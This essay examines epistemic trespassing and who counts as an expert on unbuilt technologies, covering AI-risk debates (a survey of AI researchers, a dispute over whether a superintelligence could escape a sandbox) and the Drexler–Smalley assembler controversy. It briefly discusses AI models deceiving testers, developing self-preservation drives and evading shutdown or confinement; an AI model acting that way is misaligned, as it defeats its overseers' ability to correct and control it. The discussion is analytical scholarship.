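Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, later told the public that large doses of vitamin C would help treat cancer, but clinical trials did not support this. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing. Trespassers judge questions in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it, usually relying on their competence in another field. Ballantyne points out that many questions span several fields, which makes it easy to trespass without noticing. Trespassers can argue that their skills transfer to the new field, but they need evidence for that.

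The trespassing metaphor suggests that somebody owns the land. Doctors who had run trials knew things about vitamin C that Pauling did not, but nobody has that advantage over Hinton or Pinker on the behaviour of superhuman AI. If trespassing only requires a lack of evidence and skill, then everyone who answers the question confidently is a trespasser, including people who have worked on nothing else for twenty years. The accusation would then give a listener no reason to prefer one of them to another.

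The objection that a speaker lacks expertise is more useful when the critic names an existing field. If a computer scientist claims that a superhuman AI would build molecular assemblers within a week, part of that claim is about chemistry, and a chemist is entitled to object to that part. A chemist who claims that no machine could ever make plans of its own is making a claim about computer science. In both cases, the critic can point to people who have relevant evidence that the speaker lacks.

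The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do the work of a field from people who can only discuss it competently. They call the first ability contributory expertise and the second interactional expertise. Collins spent many years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could not have done their research, but when he and a physicist answered the same written questions, other physicists could not reliably tell which was the sociologist.

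Nobody has contributory expertise in superhuman AI, because nobody has built or tested one, although many people have it in training current models or in testing them for dangerous behaviour. Interactional expertise is therefore less valuable here than in physics. Collins's answers were good because he had learned them from people who worked with detectors, whereas someone who can talk fluently about superhuman AI has learned from people who have no practical experience of it either.

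### The "wrong experts"

Even if no existing field covers the question, one group's expertise might be more relevant than the others'. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the public often listens to the wrong experts. He points out that most AI researchers do not work on safety. They specialise in a branch such as computer vision or knowledge representation, which does not make them experts in the rest of AI. He compares them to an expert on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He is more dismissive of commentators from outside AI research, including psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists". He says people readily ignore a lawyer's opinion about cancer, and should do the same with these commentators' opinions about AI safety.

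If Yampolskiy is right, some apparently strong evidence against the danger is weak. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of AI experts to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about this and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. On Yampolskiy's argument, knowing how to build AI did not qualify the panel's members to judge how dangerous it might become.

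Yampolskiy is right that skill in building a thing differs from skill in judging its dangers, but it does not follow that AI safety researchers are the right experts. Fire engineers know where to put emergency exits because investigators have studied who got out of burning buildings, and oncologists learn from treating patients. Yampolskiy concedes that superintelligent systems "don't currently exist and therefore are not subject to empirical testing for safety". For that reason he calls doubts about their risks scepticism, and reserves the harsher word "denial" for people who reject the risks of systems already in use. The lack of empirical testing limits what a safety researcher can claim to know as much as it limits what a computer-vision researcher can.

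Safety researchers know more than most AI researchers about how current models deceive testers or pursue unintended goals, because they run experiments on these behaviors. A computer-vision specialist who says that no AI system has ever done such a thing is speaking outside their expertise. But the experiments do not establish whether their results carry over to superhuman AI.

Yampolskiy also appeals to a consensus, in the AI safety community "and beyond it", that AI risk deserves serious resources. But the safety community may consist largely of people who believed in the danger before they joined, since someone who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy is unlikely to work on AI safety. A poll of AI safety specialists would therefore show great concern whether or not the danger was real. Oncologists presumably also thought cancer was dangerous before they went to medical school, but their beliefs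 can be checked against death records, which don't depend on what oncologists think.

This reply does not show that the specialists are mistaken, and a version of it applies to the people who build AI. Someone convinced that advanced AI would be a disaster has a strong reason to choose other work, so the builders may be more optimistic than their knowledge of AI would make them. In both groups, some people already held the shared view before they became experts. It would help to know how many people changed their minds after learning the subject, and in which direction.

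### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gathered evidence that bears on Yampolskiy's argument. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from Yampolskiy's 99 per cent to LeCun's effectively zero. Field examined whether familiarity with AI safety helped explain the difference. The larger surveys had recorded what AI researchers expected to happen, but not how well they knew the arguments.

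Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The ideas from AI safety were:

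- the alignment problem: how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight: how to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence: the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their main goal is
- coherent extrapolated volition: the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

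A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, 63 per cent for instrumental convergence and 77 per cent for coherent extrapolated volition. Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but around 40 per cent had at most heard of the two more specialised machine-learning ideas on the list, so ordinary specialisation explains some of the ignorance Field found.

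Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. There, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it is therefore at least 37 per cent, and higher if any of the 63 per cent had heard of it.

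Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field developed from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. These views were also linked to whether respondents wanted human-level AI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that people can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

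The three professional groups gave these average answers to six of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific, technical and mathematical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
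| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

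The safety researchers' answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated were far from everyone else's, as one would expect from both Yampolskiy's argument and the reply about selection. But there seem to have been only seven or eight safety researchers. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 respondents better than 111, which would mean eight, while every average in their column fits seven. Such a small group, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey, cannot represent AI safety researchers in general.

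The other groups have problems too. Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not answer, and Field acknowledges that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. They also answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed. This matters most for the statement about existing paradigms, because only 27 per cent agreed with it.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence is correlational. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, against 15 per cent of those who knew the idea at least fairly well. In the conclusion, Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only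 −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms and feared catastrophe, could have produced a good part of that correlation.

People's views on superhuman AI could also influence whether they read about it, since those who already fear it have more reason to do so than those who think it absurd. And familiarity with a literature doesn't prove that the literature is right, as phrenology showed.

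The survey included an experiment that could have shown cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a literature. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes Field's explanation.

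The table gives a better reason to doubt it. The statement about self-preservation is close to what instrumental convergence means. Most of the academics did not know the term, yet they agreed with the statement nearly as much as the safety researchers did. Many of them seem to have reached the idea without the literature and still thought that others exaggerate the danger. If so, they disagree with the safety researchers about a later step in the argument, perhaps whether anyone could switch such a system off.

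### Marcus Hutchins and Liron Shapira

Switching a system off, or keeping it confined, sounds like a problem for computer security. Marcus Hutchins has a strong credential in that field, and unlike a degree, it did not depend on examiners who shared his beliefs. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* describes how in 2017, aged 22, he found a kill switch for WannaCry, a self-spreading program that held computers' data to ransom. He registered an internet address that the program tried to contact, and the outbreak slowed dramatically.

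Hutchins's dispute with Liron Shapira, host of the online show Doom Debates, began with an episode titled *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. On October 29, 2026, Hutchins posted a screenshot of the announcement and added a sentence in quotation marks, to the effect that nobody should bother with cybersecurity because an imaginary AI could get past every control. He offered this as proof of "how deeply unserious these people are". Shapira replied that he had never said it. His claim was that people could not run an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and expect it to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it.

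Hutchins answered that this was easy to claim, because ASI does not exist and its believers can give it whatever powers they need to win the argument. He compared the debate to small children arguing about whose imaginary superhero would win a fight. When Shapira invited him onto the show, Hutchins said he would "sooner watch paint dry" and blocked him. Hutchins later posted that he did not believe ASI was even physically possible. This account is entirely Shapira's, and he had an interest in looking good.

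Hutchins's career equips him to answer many questions about AI and security. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) disputes the claims that AI has brought attacks to a new "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He points out that self-spreading attacks go back to 1988. Other people can check his argument. Flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his conclusions but shows that he used evidence selectively. He accepted a security company's figures for how fast intruders move but rejected its figure for AI-enabled attacks, though both came from the same data and press release.

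Sometimes an expert's claim can be checked against later events. Expel's *AI malware*, a post on the company's blog, draws on an April 2026 interview with Hutchins, who works there, and a colleague. It lists autonomous attackers among the viral claims that are misunderstood, exaggerated or wrong. In November, researchers at the security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in which, once the intruders were inside, a language model chose which commands to run and in what order. Specialists can use the records of these attacks to argue about whether they count as autonomous.

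Security experts are less reliable about the future, even in their own field. In 2025, Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the security company Kaspersky, expected attacks using AI to increase markedly over the next five years. In November 2026 he admitted that scenarios he had expected to take years had begun to come true in less than two, according to Centrum.cz's *Šéf Kaspersky přiznal omyl*. In the same commentary he made a prediction further from his expertise, dismissing the idea that AI would try to exterminate or rule humanity in the coming years.

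Hutchins's field covers part of the question of whether people could confine a superhuman AI. He knows how attackers get around controls and which defences have worked against them. But every attacker he has fought was a person or a program that a person wrote, so he cannot infer from his experience how many flaws a far more capable system would find. The same limit applies to the experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), who think that familiar security measures and policies can largely control the risks of large language models. They may well be right about language models and still be wrong about a much more capable system.

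Whether ASI is physically possible is a question for physics or computer science, established fields outside Hutchins's expertise in security. If he has an argument that it is impossible, the fact that he stopped WannaCry is no evidence that the argument is sound.

Hutchins's point about imaginary superheroes is much better, and he did not need a credential to make it. If Shapira can give ASI any ability he likes, it escapes every sandbox by definition, and knowledge of sandboxes is irrelevant. The solution is to specify the abilities in advance. If the system were said to find software flaws as well as the best human teams, but a thousand times faster, Hutchins could say a good deal about whether a particular sandbox would hold it. But if nobody can say anything serious about ASI because it does not exist, Hutchins should not be sure that it is impossible.

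Shapira does no better on the same test. He is a good source on what he said in his episode, and anyone who watches it can check whether Hutchins misquoted him. He debates AI risk for an audience and probably knows the arguments on both sides well, which would give him weak expertise. But a claim about sandboxes is partly a claim about security, where Hutchins has demonstrated skill and Shapira's account gives no sign of comparable experience. The rest of the claim concerns a system on which neither man can demonstrate expertise.

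Shapira also wrote that no one knows in detail what the transition to ASI will look like. This is compatible with being confident about the sandbox. People who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will beat them, because they have seen chess programs win. To show that some predictions about superintelligence are well founded anyway, Shapira cited the busy beaver function, which mathematicians can prove things about although no program can compute it, and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Both are good examples of careful reasoning about things that nobody can observe, but neither provides the facts about the sandbox and the machine that determine whether the sandbox would hold.

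He also expected too much of Hutchins's credential. "We're all looking up to people like him to teach us", he told his viewers. That is sensible for malware. Hutchins's years in security make him worth hearing on only one part of the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, and his misquotation, if Shapira reports it correctly, suggests that he had not paid much attention to the rest.

Zack Korman, the guest in the original episode, was better prepared. He works in security, and according to Shapira he was reading Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about AI catastrophe as early as 2016, before his views shifted. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore cannot explain his scepticism. Korman expects security failures to give humanity plenty of chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop the development of dangerous systems. His work is relevant to how people respond to a breach, but much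 less relevant to whether a superhuman AI would leave them time to respond. On that question he appealed to history, which he said is full of stories about how things could have gone poorly and never did. But a species that had died out would not be around to tell such stories, which people can recognise without a background in security.

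## Drexler, Smalley and the use of calculation

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, but the molecular assembler was a proposal to do chemistry in a way that no chemist had tried. Drexler had never worked with an assembler either, but he claimed that people who knew the relevant physics could calculate much of what it would do before anyone could build one. If he was right, calculation can partly make up for lack of experience with an unbuilt technology. The two men argued about assemblers in print from 2001 to 2003, and spent a good part of that time disputing whether the other was qualified to take part.

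### The proposal and its first critics

Drexler first made his case in a scientific journal in 1981. He argued that a molecular machine could hold a tool steady enough to work on single molecules. He reasoned that heat makes typical structures vibrate by only "a modest fraction of interatomic distances" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the public. Baum (2003) recalls in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler promised assemblers would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement. Drexler also warned in the book that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. General readers could check little of this. Drexler then wrote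 a technical version, first as his 1991 MIT thesis and then as the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

Few people criticised the physics in those years. The introduction to Garfinkel and Drexler (1990), an exchange printed in a magazine, called it a relief "to have any technical challenge". The critic, Simson Garfinkel, was a newspaper reporter, and the introduction listed his master's degree in science journalism and the three subjects he had studied at MIT, including chemistry. These credentials gave readers a reason to listen to a reporter on the subject, but did not show whether his objections were sound.

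Smalley was a much more formidable critic. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that the book had started his own work in nanotechnology. In 1996 he shared the Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and he became a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of self-replicating machines. Smalley thought such talk threatened public support for the whole field. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reproduces his remarks for a report on the programme's effects on society, in which he called self-replicating nanorobots "an impossible, childish fantasy".

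### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley gave his scientific reasons in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. Finney (2001), who posted long extracts to a mailing list, thought the article had nothing really new for readers who already knew Smalley's criticisms. But it reached far more people than any technical paper would have.

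His argument begins with the way atoms bond. The electrons that hold one atom in place respond to the positions of all the atoms nearby, so a machine that inserts a new atom disturbs its neighbours. To control the reaction, Smalley reasoned, the machine must control those neighbours too, which would require a separate manipulator for each one. Two problems follow:

- Fat fingers: manipulators consist of atoms themselves and cannot be smaller than atoms, so there is no room for enough of them in a reaction site about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across.
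- Sticky fingers: the atom being moved will bond to the manipulator, which often will not be able to release it in the right spot.

Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, and Freitas and Merkle repeated its main points in 2004. They argued that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. The physicists Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface. The other atoms need no fingers because they remain bonded to their neighbours. The ribosome, which cells use to link amino acids into proteins, also assembles precise molecules without gripping each atom.

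This reply defeats the fat fingers objection as Smalley stated it. If precise assembly always required a manipulator for every atom near the reaction, ribosomes could not make proteins.

The sticky fingers objection is better, because some tips would certainly hold on to what they carried. But Smalley wrote that release would "often" be impossible, and an assembler needs only a set of reactions in which release works. Drexler had proposed one such reaction, which is shown in a drawing printed with the later exchange. The tool brings up a small carbon molecule and inserts it into a bond on the workpiece. It then twists through 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds that join the molecule to the tool, and pulls to break the other. Whether the molecule would behave as drawn depends on the details of that reaction, which a general remark about stickiness does not address.

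In their rebuttal, Drexler's group also questioned whether Smalley had read the proposal he was attacking. He had imagined an assembler that placed up to a billion atoms a second, while *Nanosystems* proposed about a million. The group said a machine of the kind *Nanosystems* described would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds at Smalley's speed.

### Enzymes and water

On April 16, 2003, Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. Smalley promised to respond within a few weeks. After more than two months, Drexler wrote again. On December 1, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter, a reply from Smalley, a further letter from Drexler and a second reply from Smalley.

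In the April letter Drexler wrote that, "like enzymes and ribosomes", his assemblers "neither have nor need" what he called Smalley fingers. Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would use something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up particular reactions in living things, but in that sentence Drexler claimed only that all three do without fingers.

The misreading led Smalley to pose a dilemma, which was a more serious objection than his first two. If the assembler uses enzymes, it needs water, so it cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make an immense variety of materials, he wrote, but no silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If the assembler works without water, something else has to do what water does for an enzyme, which is to hold it in shape and guide its reactions. Smalley said that chemists had looked for such a chemistry for centuries,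 and he asked Drexler what it was.

Smalley overstated his case when he wrote that enzymes "can only work in water". Chemists had known since the 1980s that some also work in organic solvents containing very little water. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sided with Drexler, cited such experiments in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. So a Nobel laureate made a mistake about chemistry, but enzymes that work in organic solvents are still far from being able to build a laser.

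Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of robots. Molecules in a liquid meet by random collision, but in his factories conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together. Positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate some effects of a solvent. He wrote that, with suitably chosen reactants, each device could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

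In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm will produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the reacting atoms move in many directions at once and an arm that can move in only a few cannot steer them all. Drexler had said that a designer could change the conditions or choose a different product whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

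This is Smalley's best point, and it is much more modest than his 2001 article. If the list is short, assemblers might make a few materials well but be unable to make most products. That would refute the promise that they could build anything, but it would not show that an assembler is impossible. Smalley nevertheless ended by saying that the machine could not be built. He added that Drexler implicitly agreed, because he had failed to provide a working strategy. That does not follow, since people often believe that something is possible before they know how to do it.

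Drexler's answers were weak on detail. When Smalley asked how the machine would detect and correct errors, Drexler listed remedies from factory engineering: computers, conveyors, noise margins and spare parts. *Nanosystems* goes into far more detail, but its design for a positioning arm of about four million atoms does not specify where all the atoms go. A chemist would need that information to judge whether the structure is stable.

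### Arguments about the two men

Much of the exchange concerned the two men's standing. The magazine's introduction mentioned Smalley's Nobel Prize and Drexler's doctorate before presenting either man's arguments. The prize had helped Smalley in the press for years. In an article about his work at Rice University, MIT Technology Review assured readers that his ideas were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'" and mentioned the prize and his new $33 million research centre. Those ideas included controlling the structure of materials down to a few atoms, and a reader might have dismissed much the same idea if it had come from Drexler.

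Drexler countered by citing his own twenty years of technical publications. He wrote that he had defended his proposal successfully "again and again" in journals, in his thesis and before scientific audiences, and in a later letter he added that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. Publication is decent evidence that some referees found no obvious error. Surviving scrutiny means more when the scrutiny is thorough, and most chemists had not tried to refute the book because they had not read it. The New Atlantis (2004) similarly claimed that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he first laid out his ideas rigorously.

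Drexler ended the April letter by quoting a scientist whose research he respected, Smalley himself. Smalley had told *The Washington Monthly* in 2000 that scientists who call something possible tend to be too optimistic about dates, but that "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong". This was clever, because anyone who trusted Smalley's judgement had to explain why this judgement did not count. But the remark is about scientists in general and does not show whether a particular reaction works. Scientists are sometimes right to call something impossible, as they are with perpetual motion. The warning about optimistic dates also applied to Drexler.

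Drexler (2003) used the same method in his second open letter. He reminded Smalley that in 1999 Smalley had looked forward to building things "at the ultimate level of control", which seemed to contradict Smalley's 2001 article. A listener could fairly trust Smalley less because of such an inconsistency, but it would not show which of his two statements was true.

Smalley countered that Drexler did not understand chemistry. He wrote that he had led Drexler into a room "to talk about real chemistry" and that Drexler had walked back out into a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them. In effect Smalley was accusing him of epistemic trespassing, and the accusation had some force because chemistry is an existing field, and making and breaking bonds is chemistry even when a machine does it. But Smalley was also trespassing a little, since Drexler had told him that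 questions about error rates and failing components belonged to systems engineering.

Supporters of Drexler denied that chemists had any special authority on the subject. Freitas and Merkle compared organic chemists who comment on nanotechnology to Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." The comparison is unfair to the chemists. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives and didn't apply to a bomb that worked by splitting nuclei. Chemists know a great deal about ordinary chemical bonds, which are what an assembler would make.

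Each man also accused the other of doing harm. Drexler wrote that Smalley's denials had confused public discussion of national security and put his own colleagues at risk of "a destructive backlash". Smalley had recently read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Whether Smalley was right to reassure the children or Drexler was right to want the dangers of assemblers discussed depends on whether assemblers are possible, and neither charge helps a reader decide that.

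Outsiders found it easier to discuss motives than reaction paths. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, said that Smalley had denied the possibility of assemblers because he feared for government funding. In *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a journalist admitted that he was not qualified to decide whether either man had real science behind him, but said he had covered government enough to question the motives of those on Smalley's side. It was sensible to separate the scientific question from the question of motive. Smalley openly worried about public support, so the motive was real, and it is a reason to check his chemistry more carefully. Drexler had a motive too, because his reputation depended on assemblers being possible.

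People still use the episode to settle questions of standing. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes a passage which says that Smalley made up an unworkable approach and argued against it, and that anyone who can recognise an orthodox scientist attacking an unorthodox one whose work he hasn't read will see this. The first claim is largely true of Smalley's 2001 article. The second treats agreement as a test of the reader's understanding. The passage also leaves out Smalley's objection about the short list, which did not attack an invented position.

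### How the magazine shaped the dispute

Kaplan and Radin (2011), who study management and the history of science, examined why people came to see the exchange as a scientific controversy. They use the sociologists' term "boundary work" for efforts to settle what counts as part of a field and who may speak for it. Both Drexler and Smalley were engaged in boundary work. Drexler had introduced the word "nanotechnology" for assemblers in the mid-1980s, but by 2003 the word covered so much other research that he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

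Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine was doing boundary work too. They call publications like *Chemical & Engineering News* "para-scientific" media because they depend on close ties to scientific journals but also address other audiences. In their account, these media recruited Drexler and Smalley as part of a wider effort to reduce complex uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed views. The resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

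The printed exchange fits this account. Baum asks in the introduction whether assemblers that can work "in almost any environment" are physically possible, which is a yes-or-no question. A question about how many reactions would work, in what conditions and with what error rate would have suited the evidence better, and the two men might have found some agreement on it. The format also gave Smalley the last word, so Drexler could not answer the point about the short list in the same pages. The magazine had been reporting on the quarrel for three years before it published the exchange. William Schulz, the editor who coordinated the feature, had written the October 2000 article from which Drexler's letter quoted Smalley's dismissal of a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream".

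The magazine's format contributed to the polarisation by hardening positions that the two men had already chosen. Smalley had written "never", and Drexler had accused him of misrepresentation in a letter that journalists received.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. Ordinary engineers design with parts they can buy or make, while an exploratory engineer may use any part that known physics allows, even if nobody can make it yet. The engineer then calculates the minimum performance of a machine built from such parts, using wide safety margins to make up for what is not known. For example, if an estimate of an arm's stiffness might be wrong by a factor of two, the design has to work with an arm half as stiff as estimated.

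The engineer can also choose a design because it is easy to analyse, even if a better one exists. Diamond suits this purpose because its atoms sit in a regular, stiff lattice. The engineer concludes only that some machine of this kind would perform at least this well. This is a weaker claim than a forecast because it leaves open when anyone will build the machine and whether people will prefer a different one.

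Exploratory engineering is also a claim to authority, but a different one from Smalley's. Smalley had spent decades making molecules and knew how often they fail to do what a chemist intends. Drexler could not claim such experience with assemblers, so he offered calculations that other people could check, regardless of what they thought of him. He compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison with spaceflight is fair, because Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used Newton's mechanics in 1903 to work out how much fuel a rocket would need to reach a given speed, and his equation still holds.

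As with Szilard's chain reaction, one success does not show how often the method works. Calculations can also leave out effects that nobody thought to include. A mechanical engineer could confirm every figure for the strength of an arm and never consider what happens to the molecule at its tip. Smalley thought Drexler had made this kind of mistake.

### How far heat moves the tip

One calculation addresses a common objection to assemblers, that the constant motion of atoms due to heat would make their arms too unsteady. In a later dispute, a critic named Moskovits wrote that a nanobot's limbs "will jitter". According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*, Merkle referred him to the chapters of *Nanosystems* that deal with the problem.

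An arm that springs back when something pushes it sideways behaves like a spring. Its stiffness, s, is the force needed to move the tip by a given distance. Moving the tip a distance x stores energy equal to ½sx². In a body at temperature T, heat supplies an average energy of ½kT to each such motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

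x = √(kT/s)

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If s is 10 newtons per metre, a force of one billionth of a newton moves the tip by a tenth of a nanometre. This stiffness is modest, since a single bond between two carbon atoms is more than forty times as stiff. Dividing kT by s gives 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, and the square root is about 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the tip typically strays by roughly an eighth of a bond length.

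The tip occasionally strays further. Its displacements follow a normal distribution, so one can calculate how often it will be badly out of place. The results below assume that an error of half a bond length in one direction is enough to spoil a step.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of straying more than half a bond length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 130 |
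| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 11 million |

At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a product built in a million steps would contain about 150 errors from this cause. Doubling the stiffness would probably remove them all. This is why wide margins are so valuable in exploratory engineering. The designer needs to know only that the stiffness is comfortably above what the task requires.

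The calculation answers the objection about jitter. It relies on physics that nobody in the dispute rejected, and a reader with a calculator can repeat it without knowing whether Drexler or Smalley had the better reputation. It supports the claim that a machine could position a molecule accurately enough to control where a reaction happens.

The formula includes the temperature and the stiffness but not which atoms are at the tip, so it cannot show that the intended reaction will happen. It gives the same answer for a reaction that works and for one that leaves the molecule stuck to the tool. To compare those, chemists have to calculate how the energy changes as the atoms move, which is harder and less certain. Smalley's objection about the short list concerns whether the intended reaction will happen.

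The calculation also does not show that anyone could build the arm. A stiff, precise arm would be a good tool for making others like it, but the first would have to be made without one. Drexler proposed to get there in stages, each of which needs its own evidence: start with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution, use them to gain limited control over position, and build better machines with each generation.

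### What reviewers and experimenters found

The next serious critic, the physicist Philip Moriarty, addressed the reactions directly. He moved atoms on surfaces with microscope tips at the University of Nottingham, so his expertise was closer to the question than Drexler's or Smalley's. In 2004 Freitas had filed a patent on a method for building diamond by mechanosynthesis, which means making molecules by mechanically positioning the reactants. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group sympathetic to Drexler, asked Moriarty to expand on his criticisms of assemblers. Moriarty replied in December 2004 with an eight-page letter about the first steps of Freitas's scheme, and the two then wrote to each other at length.

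Much of their correspondence concerned what surfaces allow. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Quotations for the week*, describes the basic procedure that an assembler would have to repeat:

1. Strip the protective atom from a chosen point on a surface.
2. Pick up a building block and move it to that point.
3. Bond it there.
4. Cover any exposed bonds again if necessary.

Atoms on a bare surface often shift and bond to one another, a process physicists call reconstruction. The arrangement the tool was designed to meet may then no longer exist. Diamond coated with hydrogen atoms largely avoids this, which is why Jones considered it by far the best candidate.

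IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports a later interview in which Moriarty said that Drexler had made "a careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems*, one that took account of the main problems of surface science. But Moriarty had never understood why people claimed that the schemes would extend to practically all the elements, and he did not believe that the technique could be scaled up to make large objects from arbitrary materials.

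This is close to Smalley's short list, but Moriarty arrived at it by examining a specific proposal, and he gave Drexler credit where the chemistry supported him. He also wanted people to understand what they were criticising. In a *Nanotechnology* article on a public debate in Nottingham, Moriarty (2005) told readers that an animation of Drexler's imagined factory was well worth watching. He and Phoenix agreed to publish their letters so anyone could follow the argument, though they left out some passages from Drexler that he did not want to make public.

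Drexler had twice asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 he got something similar when the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*, a review of the government's nanotechnology programme, included a section on molecular manufacturing. The committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems and did not call the systems impossible, but it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions they would carry out, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's view that there appeared to be no experiments to support predictions of reliability, and its recommendation that researchers carry some out.

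The committee called Drexler's kind of work "visionary engineering analysis". Supporters could welcome its call for experiments, though critics could point to the lack of them. The committee's verdict seems right, and it is more useful than Drexler's or Smalley's position in 2003 because the committee identified which quantities the calculations had not established.

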